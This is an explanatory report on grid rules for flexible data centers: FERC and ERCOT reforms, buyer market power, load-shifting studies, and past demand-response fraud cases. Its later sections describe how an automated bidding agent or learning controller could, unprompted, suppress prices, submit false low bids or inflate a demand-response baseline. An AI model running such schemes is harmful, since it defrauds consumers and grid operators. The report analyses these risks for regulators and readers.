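A bidding agent can't use a price to refuse one of these orders. To be ready to comply, it has to keep enough jobs pausable, or enough fuel and battery charge to replace the power. If it has already postponed all its flexible work to avoid a high price, it may have nothing left to cut except live inference.

### The FERC orders of June 2026

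On the day Texas approved its provisional category, FERC issued orders to the six grid operators under its jurisdiction: PJM, MISO (much of the central US), SPP (the Great Plains), CAISO (most of California), NYISO (New York) and ISO New England. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) cites "a host of urgent challenges" in serving new large loads while keeping the grid reliable and power affordable.

These were show cause orders, which require an operator either to justify its existing rules or to change them. FERC listed five subjects for reform:

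- how operators study requests for transmission service
- who pays for new lines
- loads that share a site with generation
- transmission services for flexible loads
- how operators study generators that serve a large load nearby

Standard transmission service assumes that a customer wants power at all hours, so the operator has to build enough lines for the customer's full load. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* explains that FERC wants operators to consider services for customers who can limit their use, including temporary service while new lines are being built. These services are called non-firm because the operator may interrupt them.

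Replies were originally due August 17, but operators could ask for up to 90 more days if they planned to file new rules of their own, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. FERC's David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

### Non-firm service approved so far

SPP moved first, with FERC approving its process for "high impact large loads" in January 2026. Wright & Talisman's *The HILLs Have Ayes* (2026) describes the process as covering loads of 50 MW or more and imposing continuing operating requirements on them. According to SPP, the study takes 90 days if the load is paired with new or planned generation. In June FERC approved a non-firm version. Utility Dive reports that this version lets a data center use spare transmission capacity for up to seven years while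 it obtains firm service, if the data center accepts cuts during grid emergencies.

In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to offer three new kinds of transmission service to data centers built next to power stations. The National Law Review reports that in June 2026 FERC largely upheld that decision but accepted only part of PJM's proposed rules.

With firm contract demand, the customer reserves a fixed amount of grid power. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that PJM plans the grid and buys capacity only for that amount, and the customer pays a penalty for exceeding it. If the 200 MW site had a 60 MW generator next door, it could reserve 140 MW. Its agent would have to keep the site's load at or below 140 MW whenever the generator was out of service.

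With non-firm contract demand, the customer pays for transmission as it uses it, and PJM has no duty to serve the load when the grid has no spare capacity, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*. The third service is an interim one for customers that want full firm service and accept interruptions until PJM finishes the necessary lines.

PJM also proposed to let new data centers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to be the first to lose power in a shortage. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9, 2026, because it intruded on state jurisdiction and might discriminate among customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) reports that the decision leaves the matter largely to the states. FERC evidently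 doesn't object to interruption as such, since it had approved SPP's interruptible service four months earlier. But a data center in PJM may face one set of rules for cuts when lines are full and another, from its state, for cuts when power stations can't meet demand.

### What the six operators proposed in November

All six operators responded to FERC with new rules instead of defending the old ones. The fullest public summary is *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that takes many of its figures from the law firm Holland & Knight. It is a weaker source than the filings, and the details may change before FERC makes its decision. RMI, an energy research group, says the comment period ends around December 15.

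| Operator | Date filed | When a non-firm load has to cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO New England | November 13 | At $250 per MWh |
| NYISO | November 16 | At $200 per MWh |
| MISO | November 16 | At $100 per MWh |
| SPP | November 18–19 | At $25 per MWh |
| PJM | November 16 | Within five minutes of PJM's call |
| CAISO | November 16 | No explicit price |

Gayed doesn't make clear which price the triggers refer to. If they refer to the ordinary energy price, SPP's $25 trigger would be very severe, since it is about a third of PJM's average real-time price in the first half of 2026. They may instead refer to the cost of relieving a congested power line, which is zero much of the time.

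On either reading, the operator's tariff, rather than the bidding agent, sets the price at which the load is cut. Live inference is worth up to $1,430 per MWh to the 200 MW site, which would never choose to stop it at $100. A $100 trigger would force the site to stop any inference running on the non-firm part of its connection. Its agent would therefore forecast the trigger and move jobs beforehand, so that only work that can wait is running on non-firm power when the cut happens.

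PJM would open its three new services to any qualifying large load, including those without an adjacent generator. It would also study new loads and new generators together in 12 months, about half the present time. The penalties are the harshest in Gayed's account. A customer loses the service for 120 days after missing one order to cut its load, and permanently after missing a second. If the 200 MW site took 60 MW on these terms, a 120-day suspension would cost it up to $247 million in processor rent.

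The other operators put more weight on load flexibility, customers bringing their own capacity, and clearer costs. MISO would charge a $250,000 application fee that it keeps even if the developer never builds the site. SPP would cap the region's share of the cost of a new customer's line upgrades at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. These costs discourage speculative requests but do little to change how a data center operates after it connects.

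### Who decides, and what happens if the load doesn't follow

The table compares the three arrangements, using ERCOT's and PJM's rules as examples.

| | Operator dispatches the load on its bid | Load watches prices and decides alone | Operator cuts the load in an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | ERCOT's provisional category | Any site that pays the real-time price | ERCOT's emergency service, PJM's proposed non-firm services |
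| Who decides | ERCOT, using the site's bid curve | The site or its software | The operator |
| Notice | A new instruction about every five minutes | None to the operator | 10 or 30 minutes in ERCOT, five in PJM |
| Telemetry | Live measurements to ERCOT | A billing meter is enough | An electronic instruction through the scheduling entity in ERCOT |
| Penalty | Review, then loss of everything above the firm amount | None, though the site pays the market price | In PJM, suspension and then termination |

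The middle column has the fewest obligations. A site whose contract passes through the real-time price needs no special registration to pause fine-tuning at $76. The grid operator has to forecast that reaction as part of ordinary demand, and if the forecast is wrong, it dispatches too much or too little generation. The agent can change its thresholds at any time without filing anything, so the operator has no bid to review afterwards.

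A data center that already has a firm connection gains little by letting the grid operator dispatch its load. It could then sell reserves, but the reserve market is small compared with the value of its computing. New sites have more to gain because ERCOT and the FERC-regulated operators can offer them power years earlier in exchange for control. The loads that operators can monitor and direct will therefore tend to be new ones, while existing data centers can keep setting their own consumption.

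PJM's proposed services and the price triggers make dispatch harder to distinguish from emergency curtailment. A load that has to cut at $100 per MWh may do so on many days without an emergency, even though it has submitted no bid. The important difference for market power is whether the site's own software chose the price, while the physical safety of the grid depends more on whether the operator knows in advance that the load will change.

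### What the rules require of the software

None of these rules sets requirements for the software that makes the bids. FERC's five subjects for reform don't include bidding software. ERCOT's rule makes the scheduling entity responsible for every bid it submits for a controllable load, including bids that ERCOT has adjusted, and doesn't distinguish between bids from traders and bids from neural networks. The only step that requires a person is the commitment to the provisional category, which someone with authority to bind the company has to sign in front of a notary. After that, software could submit every bid without anyone reading it. ERCOT's market monitor offered no opinion on the rule.

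ERCOT doesn't let a bid curve offer to buy more power at a higher price than at a lower one. It may also override a controllable load's settings in dispatch if the load's participation is harming reliability. Both checks apply to any bidding agent, whatever its design, but they concern the shape of a bid and its physical effects, so a bid that moved the price to the data center's benefit could pass both.

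Under NPRR1188, if an agent fails to bid, ERCOT inserts a bid at the value of lost load, its estimate of what a blackout costs consumers per megawatt-hour. Dispatch will then keep the site running at almost any price. If the agent crashed on a day of shortage, its owner would buy power for document processing at thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour, even though the work was worth delaying at $61.

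The owner also has to build the penalties into the agent's objective, because the operator's rules can't do that. At the delay costs used earlier, postponing the 60 MW for an hour costs the site about $1,900, which is trivial compared with a 120-day suspension. But an agent whose objective covers only energy, delay and market revenue would count the $1,900 and not the penalties, so it could ignore PJM's first order.

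## Can a data center move prices in its own favour without breaking a rule?

A data center usually can if it is large enough. A buyer that uses less power may push the market price down and then pay the lower price on everything it still buys. Economists call this buyer market power, or monopsony power. No general rule requires a data center to run its computers, and a site that actually switches them off hasn't deceived anyone. Whether the cut is profitable depends mostly on how steeply the price rises with demand and how much power the site has already bought at a fixed price.

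### What the price effect is worth

In the three-generator example, demand is 1,550 MW, including the data center's 200 MW, and generator C sets the price at $120 per MWh. The data center pays $24,000 for the hour. If it cuts 60 MW, demand falls to 1,490 MW, which A and B can supply, and the price drops to $40 per MWh. The data center then pays $5,600 for its remaining 140 MW, saving $18,400.

Of that saving, $7,200 comes from not buying 60 MWh at the old price of $120 per MWh. The other $11,200 comes from the lower price, because the site still buys 140 MWh and each one costs $80 less. The total of $18,400 is about $307 for each MWh cut, so the cut pays whenever the lost computing is worth less than that. A price-taker would stop only work worth less than $120 per MWh.

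The site's postponable work normally has bid prices of $61 and $76, so even a price-taker would pause it at $120, and the fall in price would be a bonus. But those bid prices rise as deadlines approach. Suppose running the work now is worth $200 per MWh. A price-taker would run it and a price-maker would stop it, with these results for the hour:

| | What changes | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
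| Data center | Saves $18,400 on power, loses $12,000 of computing | +$6,400 |
| Other consumers | Pay $80 less for each of 1,350 MWh | +$108,000 |
| Generators | Lose $126,400 of revenue, avoid $6,400 of costs | −$120,000 |
| Society | Gives up $12,000 of computing to avoid $6,400 of costs | −$5,600 |

Other consumers gain about 17 times as much as the data center, so they have little reason to complain. All of these gains come from generators' revenue. ERCOT relies on high prices to attract investment, so if large buyers regularly suppressed them, investors would build fewer power stations, and consumers could lose some of their gain later. But if data centers dependably use less electricity when demand peaks, the grid also needs fewer power stations. The one-hour example can't show which effect is larger.

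A small change to the bidding software is enough to produce this behavior. In the optimisation problem described earlier, the price πₜ was a number that the agent took as given. A price-maker treats it as a function of its own load, πₜ(Lₜ), so using one more megawatt-hour costs

πₜ + Lₜ × (dπₜ/dLₜ)

Buying an extra unit of electricity costs a data center the price of that unit plus any resulting increase in the bill for the rest of the electricity it buys. A programmer can write that increase into an optimiser. A reinforcement learning controller could learn to act on it without being programmed to, provided that its load affects prices in the market where it trains.

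### Saving, market power and manipulation

A data center that pauses work worth $76 because power costs $120 is simply saving money, and this makes the market more efficient. If it pauses work worth $200 to bring the price down, it is exercising market power. Its metered load falls by the same 60 MW in both cases, so an outsider would need to know what the computing was worth to tell them apart.

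Market manipulation requires fraud or deception, such as claiming payment for a reduction that never happened. The two cuts above involve neither. FERC screens sellers for market power before it lets them charge market prices, but buyers don't need its permission to buy.

### When the incentive disappears

A fixed-price purchase weakens the incentive to push prices down, and can reverse it. In general,

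price effect = fall in price × (energy used after the cut − energy already bought)

If the site has bought nothing in advance, the price effect is $80 × 140 = $11,200, as before. If it bought all 200 MWh in the day-ahead market, the price effect is $80 × (140 − 200) = −$4,800, because the site is now selling 60 MWh back and its own cut has lowered the price it receives from $120 to $40. It earns $2,400 from the sale instead of $7,200.

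Buyers in PJM purchase nearly all of their power day-ahead, so most have little to gain from lowering the real-time price alone. To lower day-ahead prices too, a price-maker would have to bid for less power in that market or cut its load so often that other traders came to expect it.

The example also has an unusually steep supply curve. The 60 MW cut is about 4% of demand there, but would be less than 0.1% of ERCOT's record peak. A change that small noticeably moves prices only when the whole grid is very short of power, or when full lines cut the site off from cheaper generators. PJM's penalty prices could give a small cut this effect near a full line. If a modest cut brought an overloaded line in Data Center Alley back under its limit, the penalty would no longer count toward local prices, and each site near the line would pay less for all the power it was still buying at the real-time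 price.

### Moving load towards a higher price

A company with several data centers can influence electricity prices without doing less computing. Brenner, Roald and Amin (2025), in *Strategic Data Center Load Shifting*, show that it may even profit by moving work to a place where power costs more.

The simplest model has two zones with no line between them. Ordinary consumers use 800 MW in each zone, and the company uses 400 MW in zone A. Zone A has 1,000 MW of generation at $0 per MWh and 200 MW at $25. Zone B has 1,200 MW at $40. Zone A needs all of its generation, so the price there is $25 and the company pays $10,000 an hour.

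If the company moves 200 MW to zone B, the free generators can just meet the remaining demand in zone A, and the price there drops to zero. The company pays 200 × $40 = $8,000 in zone B and nothing in zone A, so it saves $2,000. But generators in zone B have replaced 200 MW of $25 power with $40 power, which raises the total cost of generation by $3,000. The move is profitable because

price drop in A × load left in A > difference in price between B and A × load moved

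Here the left side is $25 × 200 = $5,000 and the right side is $15 × 200 = $3,000.

This behavior can also make a new power line look more valuable than it is. In a second example, Brenner and colleagues add more expensive generators and connect the zones with a line whose size they vary.

| Line between the zones | Generation cost if the company stays put | Generation cost if it minimises its own bill |
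| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $57,000 | $59,000 |
| 100 MW | $56,000 | $59,000 |
| 200 MW | $55,000 | $55,000 |

With fixed demand, each extra 100 MW of line saves $1,000 an hour by carrying cheap power from A to B. With a strategic company, the first 100 MW saves nothing, because the company responds by moving another 100 MW of load from A to B, which uses up the added capacity. Market prices still differ between the zones, so a planner who relied on them would think a slightly larger line was worth building. Once the line exceeds about 107 MW, keeping the price low in zone A costs the company more than it saves, so the company stops doing it. A 200 MW line therefore saves $4,000 an hour, twice its value with fixed demand. A planner who assumed fixed demand would overvalue a 100 MW line and undervalue a 200 MW one.

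### How often would this happen on a larger grid?

*Strategic Spatial Load Shifting and Market Efficiency* (Brenner, Deka and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to networks of any shape. It proves that if the company can't change which lines are full or which generators set prices by shifting load, the shift that minimises its bill also minimises the cost of generation. The company then has no market power. The two goals can conflict only when the company shifts just enough load to reach a point where the price is about to jump.

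In the three-zone example, when the company can move half of its load, the shift that is best for the company lowers its cost from $17.60 to $15.25 per MWh and raises the system's cost from $47.20 to $48.83. The shift that is best for the system would lower the company's cost to $15.32, only 7 cents above the company's best result. It would also lower the system's cost to $44.90, which is $3.93 less than under the company's preferred shift.

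The study then simulates a year of hourly markets on a standard synthetic test grid with 73 buses, or connection points. One company runs four 250 MW data centers and uses about a fifth of all energy. Up to half of its load can move between sites. The table compares the company moving that load to minimise its own bill with a planner moving it to minimise the cost of generation.

| Annual change | Company minimises its bill | Planner minimises system cost |
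| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's power bill | −$30.6 million (12.6%) | −$23.1 million (9.5%) |
| Other consumers' bills | −$23.0 million (2.5%) | −$3.4 million (0.4%) |
| Generators' profits | −$20.1 million (3.9%) | +$5.6 million (1.1%) |
| Cost of generation | −$4.2 million (0.8%) | −$4.7 million (0.9%) |

Over the year, even the self-interested company lowers the cost of generation, by most of the amount the planner could. It raises the cost in 10.7% of hours, or in 4.6% if it can move only a quarter of its load. The main effect is a transfer of money to consumers.

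Generators fund only part of that transfer. Consumers save $53.6 million, but generators' revenue falls by only $24.3 million (the lost profit plus the avoided costs). The other $29.3 million comes from congestion revenue, which a grid operator collects when buyers beyond a full line pay more than generators on the near side receive. US grid operators pass most of this money to the holders of transmission rights. Brenner and colleagues don't count those holders as a group, so their finding that the planner's approach benefits everyone is overstated.

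### Waiting for a cheaper hour

Delaying work gives the company more influence than moving it between zones, because a delay changes the total demand in each hour. *Market Efficiency and Capacity Investment under Flexible Price-Making Loads* (Brenner, Deka and Amin, 2026) compares the two on the same test grid. The company has 250 MW in each of three zones and can shift a quarter of it. Delaying work could save the system up to $2.7 million a year, and moving it could save up to $0.58 million. Both savings are less than half a percent of generation costs. A company minimising its own bill achieves 75% of the possible saving from delaying work and 93% of the possible saving from moving it.

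Most of the loss comes from flexibility that the company chooses not to use. On one simulated day, the planner adds 187.5 MW of computing to the hours when demand is lowest. The company adds only 92 MW, because adding the full amount would exhaust the cheapest generator and raise the price from $24.50 to $25.04. The company would pay this small increase on all of its load in those hours. Adding less computing cuts its bill by $880 compared with the planner's schedule, but reduces the system's savings by $1,180.

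This form of market power would be hard to notice, since the company has only moved less work than it could. It also varies by season. In July and August, when the grid relies on coal and gas plants with similar costs, the company captures about 95% of the available savings. In April it captures only 44%, because demand is often near the point where the grid goes from using renewable and nuclear power, at $8 or less, to needing coal, at about $23.

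The study also varies generation and line capacity to see what flexible load could replace. Delaying work is worth about 40% less with the largest fleet of coal and gas plants than with the smallest, so it partly substitutes for those plants. The value of moving work falls by more than 80% as line capacity rises from half to 1.3 times the original level, so it substitutes for power lines. Extra renewable generation makes both kinds of flexibility more valuable.

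In these investment results, halving the capacity of the lines triples the potential value of moving work, but the share that the company delivers falls from 93% to 72%. A regulator counting on data centers to make up for missing lines would therefore get a smaller share of that value in the places that most needed help. The simulations only change how much equipment exists, and don't model a company deciding whether to build a power station or a line.

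### What the models assume

In all three studies, one company knows every generator's cost and every line's limit, and everyone else is passive. Generators offer power at cost whatever the company does. The company pays the locational price for all its power, with no fixed-price contracts, and it can move or delay computing at no cost up to a set limit. When a price is about to jump and could take either of two values, the models assume the company pays the lower one. Most of these assumptions exaggerate its market power. A real bidding agent would have to guess where the jumps were, and a slightly wrong guess could leave it paying the higher price in both zones.

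The models also leave out the time and cost of starting power stations, which could make a data center's influence on prices larger or smaller. They include only one strategic buyer, so they don't show whether several would interfere with each other or learn to coordinate.

The savings depend heavily on the set-up. Moving a quarter of the load saved the system $3.1 million a year in the four-site study and about $0.54 million in the three-site one, although both used versions of the same test grid. The mechanism looks solid because it follows from charging every buyer the same price at each location, but the dollar figures are weak evidence about any real grid.

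### Avoiding the peak in Texas

Large consumers in Texas can legally lower their bills without influencing energy prices. ERCOT's transmission charges depend on a customer's use during four short intervals a year, the moments of highest demand in June, July, August and September. Utilities call this method 4CP, for four coincident peaks. A large customer that uses no power in those intervals pays almost nothing towards the transmission system the next year, however much it uses the rest of the time.

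Suppose the charge is $60,000 a year for each megawatt of average use at the four peaks. If the 200 MW site cuts 60 MW in all four intervals, it saves $3.6 million. The operator can't know in advance which afternoon will set the month's peak, so the site might cut for three hours on each of 20 hot days. Those cuts total 3,600 MWh, so the saving is $1,000 per MWh. The site would pause any work worth less than that, including work it would run at an energy price of $300 per MWh. If better forecasts reduced the cuts to two hours on each of 10 days, the saving would rise to $3,000 per MWh. Stopping even live inference worth $1,430 per MWh would then be profitable, if customers would tolerate it.

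Other customers pay for most of what the site saves. Transmission owners recover a fixed, approved cost, and the commission divides it by total peak demand to set the rate, so when one customer lowers its share, the others pay more. Avoiding peaks reduces the total cost only if it leads utilities to build fewer lines, and they are building many. Life:Powered (2026), a Texas energy advocacy group, estimates that planned high-voltage projects could add more than $3 billion a year to transmission charges. Spread over ERCOT's record peak, that is about $35,000 per megawatt a year, so a site would save much more by avoiding the peaks.

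Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner with a large site in Texas, announced $31.7 million in power credits for August 2023, more than three times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month. About $24 million came from reselling power from its long-term contracts at market prices during a heat wave, and most of the rest came from demand response. Lower transmission charges are a separate benefit. A miner that resells contracted power gains from high prices, so it has the opposite incentive to the buyer in the three-generator example.

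Texas may soon replace the 4CP method. Senate Bill 6 requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas to change its rules on transmission costs by December 31, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery*. The commission's *Proposal for Publication of Amendments* (2026), issued in July, would replace the four summer peaks with twelve monthly ones. Avoiding one peak would then save a twelfth of the annual charge instead of a quarter. If the site still cut its load for 15 hours each month, its saving would fall from $1,000 to about $333 per MWh, which is still enough to justify pausing fine-tuning.

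A second part of the proposal would do more to discourage peak avoidance. Large customers would pay for a minimum level of demand, based on their contracted or actual peak, even if they used less during the monthly peaks. If the minimum for the site were 200 MW, cutting to 140 MW would save nothing on transmission. The minimum would last 20 years, but the Public Utility Commission of Texas asked for comments on lowering it over time. It also asked whether data centers and cryptocurrency mines should have their own rates.

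NRG, which sells electricity to Texas households, urged the commission to make sure that residential customers don't pay more than their fair share. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission's July proposal would have used large customers' connection fees to reduce what everyone else pays for transmission, but that the commission dropped a planned nonrefundable fee in September.

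### ERCOT's cap on load bids

ERCOT's new rule for Provisional Controllable Load Resources sets a maximum for their bids but no minimum. The maximum, called an Adjusted Bid Cap, exists to protect power lines.

After each dispatch run, ERCOT lists the lines that are close to the maximum price it will pay to avoid an overload, using a threshold of 90%. If one of those lines is still full in the next run, ERCOT checks how much each provisional load affects it. The measure is the shift factor, which is the change in flow on the line for each megawatt of change at the site. The cap applies if cutting 1 MW at the site would take at least 0.02 MW off the line. It equals

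maximum price for the line × size of the shift factor + general energy price − 1 cent

If several lines qualify, ERCOT uses the one that gives the lowest cap.

Suppose the maximum price for the line is $4,500, the shift factor is 0.2 and the general energy price is $40. The cap is then 0.2 × $4,500 + $40 − $0.01 = $939.99. If the site bids $1,430 to keep live inference running on the dispatchable part of its connection, ERCOT replaces the bid with $939.99. That is one cent less than the cost of serving the site when the line reaches its maximum price, so dispatch cuts the site instead of overloading the line. With a shift factor of 0.02, the cap would be $129.99.

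Agentic Infrastructure's *ERCOT Batch Workshop #3* (2026), slides from a company that took part in ERCOT's consultation, proposes a much looser rule that would cap bids only where the shift factor exceeds 0.5. It argues that loads deserve more lenient treatment because they lack generators' market power and incentive to withhold. With a $4,500 maximum, the lowest cap would then be about $2,250 before adding the energy price, so the site could always bid the full value of its inference.

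The argument is reasonable for high bids. A generator that withholds power can raise the price it receives, but a load that bids high only risks paying more. The argument fails for low bids, because a buyer profits by withholding demand, as the company in the Brenner simulations does. ERCOT's threshold of 0.02 is far stricter than the one Agentic Infrastructure proposed, but it doesn't address that problem either.

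The example of the three generators shows how a low bid can reduce what the site pays. Suppose the grid operator dispatches the site on an honest bid curve, with 140 MW of inference at $1,430, 40 MW of fine-tuning at $76 and 20 MW of document processing at $61. Once everyone else and the inference have power, generator B has 10 MW left, which goes to fine-tuning. Another megawatt would have to come from C at $120, which is more than the fine-tuning bid, so that bid sets the price at $76. The site pays 150 × $76 = $11,400. If it had bid $41 for fine-tuning and $39 for document processing, it would have received the same 150 MW at $41 and paid $6,150.

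The Adjusted Bid Cap doesn't prevent this, because both false bids are low. Under its rules, ERCOT also doesn't adjust the bids of other controllable loads to limit market power, and the same exemption was in the rules in April 2025. Generators face much tighter limits. When too few of them compete to relieve a full line, ERCOT caps their offers near their estimated costs.

A matching floor for loads would be difficult to set. A regulator can estimate a gas plant's costs from fuel prices and the plant's efficiency, but the value of a computing job depends on private contracts and deadlines and can change within hours. A floor set too high would force a data center to buy power for work it had good reason to postpone. No floor would apply to a site that sets its own load without submitting a bid.

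## Which past manipulation schemes could a flexible data center repeat?

Inflating its baseline is the scheme a flexible data center could repeat most easily, because it can very cheaply move computing into the hours that set the baseline. It could also sell a service and then claim a fault when delivery became expensive, or move load between sites to raise the value of a financial contract. Flexible computing helps less with selling capacity that doesn't exist, because that fraud relies mostly on false paperwork.

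All of these schemes involve deception, unlike the price effects in the previous section. FERC has pursued paper mills, battery owners, a bank and several aggregators (firms that sign up many consumers and sell their combined load reductions).

Some of these cases are better evidence than others that the conduct was illegal. In a penalty order, FERC's commissioners find that a firm broke the law, but the firm can contest the penalty in federal court. In a settlement, the firm usually accepts a statement of facts and pays without admitting or denying a violation. The table gives each case's outcome, taken from FERC's list of enforcement cases. None of the cases ended in a final court ruling on whether the conduct was manipulation.

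| Firm | Penalty | Repayment | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rumford Paper | $10 million, of which it paid $200,000 | $2.8 million | Settled in 2013, no admission |
| Lincoln Paper and Tissue | $5 million | $379,016 | FERC found a violation in 2013; settled in 2016, no admission |
| Competitive Energy Services and Richard Silkman | $1.3 million | $166,841 | FERC found violations in 2013; settled in 2020 for 15% of the original penalties |
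| Ketchup Caddy and Philip Mango | $26.5 million | $506,502 | FERC found violations in 2024; pending |
| Voltus and Gregg Dixon | $11.9 million | $7.1 million | Settled in 2025, no admission |
| American Efficient | $722 million | $410 million | FERC found violations in April 2026; pending |
| Terra-Gen | $4.95 million | $681,007 | Settled in 2026; admitted some violations but not manipulation |
| OhmConnect | $141,094 | $8,906 | Settled in 2023, no admission |
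| Leapfrog Power | $73,880 | $46,120 | Settled in 2023, no admission |
| Deutsche Bank Energy Trading | $1.5 million | $172,645 | Settled in 2013 |

### Inflated baselines

In 2005, ISO New England began paying large consumers to cut their grid purchases on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. It set each new consumer's baseline by averaging the consumer's metered use in each hour over its first five business days. It then updated the baseline daily, leaving out any day when it had accepted the consumer's offer to cut load. A consumer whose offer was accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely. This was easy to arrange because consumers could offer as low as $50 per MWh, which was usually below the market price, and still receive the market price.

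Rumford Paper's mill in Maine used about 95 MW and generated nearly all of it on site. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the energy consultancy Competitive Energy Services proposed that the mill turn down its generator during the five measuring days. The mill's managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultancy assured them it was.

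FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the consultancy found that the mill's grid purchases rose to between 30 and 45 MW shortly before 7 each morning and fell back to between 5 and 10 MW at 6 p.m. After the five days, the mill resumed running its generator normally and offered a reduction almost every weekday for six months, usually at the minimum price. ISO New England paid $36,193 for the first day alone.

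The mill expected to spend about $120,000 on extra grid power, which its share of the payments would cover in about four days. New England consumers paid $3.3 million for reductions that never happened. The mill received 85% of that and the consultancy 5%. The rest went to Constellation NewEnergy, which had enrolled the mill without knowing it had turned down its generator.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a smaller mill, raised its purchases from about 16 to 19 MW in the measuring hours. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) puts the cost of the extra power at about $10,000. Lincoln received $379,016. Its baseline did fall, from 19.4 to 17.7 MW, because the mill missed the deadline for offers on a few days.

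Competitive Energy Services denied breaking any rules and argued that the programme had a design flaw and had since ended, Turkel reported. The baseline formula was flawed because it excluded days with accepted offers, which let a false baseline last for months. ISO New England proposed raising the minimum offer so that fewer offers would succeed and baselines would adjust more often. The flaw doesn't make the mills' conduct honest, though. FERC found that Lincoln offered to reduce load when it had no intention of doing so.

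The problem also arose outside New England. In 2013, the aggregator Enerwise Global Technologies settled a case about an inflated baseline in PJM. It repaid $20,726 and paid a $780,000 penalty, according to FERC's list.

### The data center version of baseline inflation

A data center could do the same thing without a generator. Suppose a site normally draws 100 MW in the afternoon and runs 20 MW of batch jobs for four hours at night. On each of the five measuring days, its software runs those jobs from 2 to 6 p.m. instead, which raises the baseline for those hours to 120 MW. The jobs then go back to the night. When the grid operator calls a four-hour event at $500 per MWh, the site draws its usual 100 MW and earns

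(120 − 100) × 4 × $500 = $40,000

for no reduction at all.

The site would have run the same jobs anyway, so its only cost is the difference between afternoon and night prices. If that difference is $20 per MWh, moving 400 MWh of work over the five days costs $8,000. The payment for a single event is five times that. The data center only has to reschedule work that can wait, whereas the paper mills had to replace cheap power from their own generators.

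An optimiser could find this strategy without anyone suggesting it. The objective described earlier subtracts market revenue from the site's costs. If that revenue includes demand response payments and the model includes the baseline formula, the cheapest schedule will include running jobs in the hours when the baseline is measured. The law requires intent, so it is less clear who would be liable.

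A schedule that inflates a site's payment can look legitimate. A site that expects a shortage at 4 p.m. may run its batch jobs at 2 p.m. so that it can cut more load later, which is what a grid operator would want. But if the operator adjusts baselines using load in the hours just before an event, the early work also raises the site's payment. The load data alone wouldn't show which effect the software was optimizing for.

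A site could also move its batch jobs to the afternoon permanently and pause them whenever the grid operator calls an event. In the example, this costs $1,600 a day, so it pays only if events occur at least once every 25 days. The reduction would be real, because the jobs would otherwise have been running. The consumer payments would still be partly wasteful, because the site moved the jobs into expensive hours so it could sell the reduction. FERC's case against the mills would fit this site less well, because the mills resumed normal operation as soon as the measuring days ended.

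A false reduction would be harder to detect when combined with a real one. If the site with the 120 MW baseline also pauses 20 MW of fine-tuning, its load drops to 80 MW and it collects payment for a 40 MW reduction, half of which is false. Its meter still shows a clear response to the event, whereas the mills' meters showed none.

A company with several data centers could collect demand response payments without a false baseline. It could enrol one site and, when an event begins, move 60 MW of jobs to another site in the same region that isn't enrolled. The first site's load would fall, and the company would earn $120,000 over four hours at $500 per MWh, but the region would use as much power as before. The move would help if it relieved an overloaded line between the sites, but not if the whole region was short of generation. Whether it broke a rule would depend on whether the programme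 counted the company's sites together. Flexible computing makes this abuse much more practical than it would be for a paper mill, which can't move its production to another building within minutes.

### Capacity that doesn't exist

Emergencies are rare, so a consumer that sells capacity may collect payments for years before anyone tests its promise to cut load.

According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024), Philip Mango and a programmer, Todd Meinershagen, used Ketchup Caddy, a company Mango had set up to sell a car accessory, to register electricity customers for MISO's capacity auctions without telling them. Meinershagen wrote a tool that collected customers' data from the website of Ameren, an Illinois utility. MISO accepted a "mock test" in place of a real reduction in electricity use, so the pair submitted graphs showing hours when each customer's use had happened to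 fall.

Ketchup Caddy sold 211 MW in the 2019 auction, 303 MW in 2020 and 372 MW in 2021. MISO removed it in October 2021, and an anonymous tip led to FERC's investigation. Meinershagen settled in 2022, admitted the company's violations and repaid $525,452. Mango and the company never responded to the charges, so FERC treated the facts as admitted, which makes its finding a weaker test of the law than a contested case. FERC's list, which runs to November 2026, still shows the penalties as pending.

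Voltus is an established aggregator, and most of its customers were real. But Voltus accepted in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025) that ten customers in its first MISO auction had never agreed to take part. They made up about 8% of the 226.9 MW it sold. Under its chief executive, Gregg Dixon, Voltus also registered some genuine customers at close to their peak demand, as if they could shut down completely. Dixon planned to sign up more customers later to cover the shortfall.

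The Voltus facts are more ambiguous than Ketchup Caddy's. A MISO employee had told Voltus it wouldn't need to show evidence of contracts, and MISO had indicated it could be flexible about replacing customers after the auction. A contractor who handled registrations thought the rules didn't clearly forbid Dixon's approach but that it went against their "spirit". In October 2021 MISO began requiring aggregators to upload the signature pages of their contracts.

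American Efficient's case is by far the largest. FERC found that the company paid retailers and manufacturers small sums for data on their sales of energy-efficient products, claimed the resulting energy savings as its own, and sold them as capacity in PJM and MISO. In FERC's view, the company had done nothing to cause those savings, so consumers paid for capacity they would have had anyway. The $722 million penalty equals almost four-fifths of all the civil penalties FERC counts since 2007, excluding pending cases.

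American Efficient denies wrongdoing. It argues that the grid operators repeatedly approved its plans and received what they paid for (Camacho, 2026, *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*). The company also challenged FERC's power to bring the case, partly because it had not had a jury trial. A federal court in North Carolina rejected that challenge in December 2025, reasoning that the Federal Power Act already provides for a new trial in federal court before a penalty takes effect. The company can still contest the finding of fraud in that trial. FERC listed both the penalty and the repayment as pending in November 2026.

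Data centers could copy each of these schemes:

- A company that rents space to tenants with their own computers could register the tenants' load without their consent, as Ketchup Caddy did.
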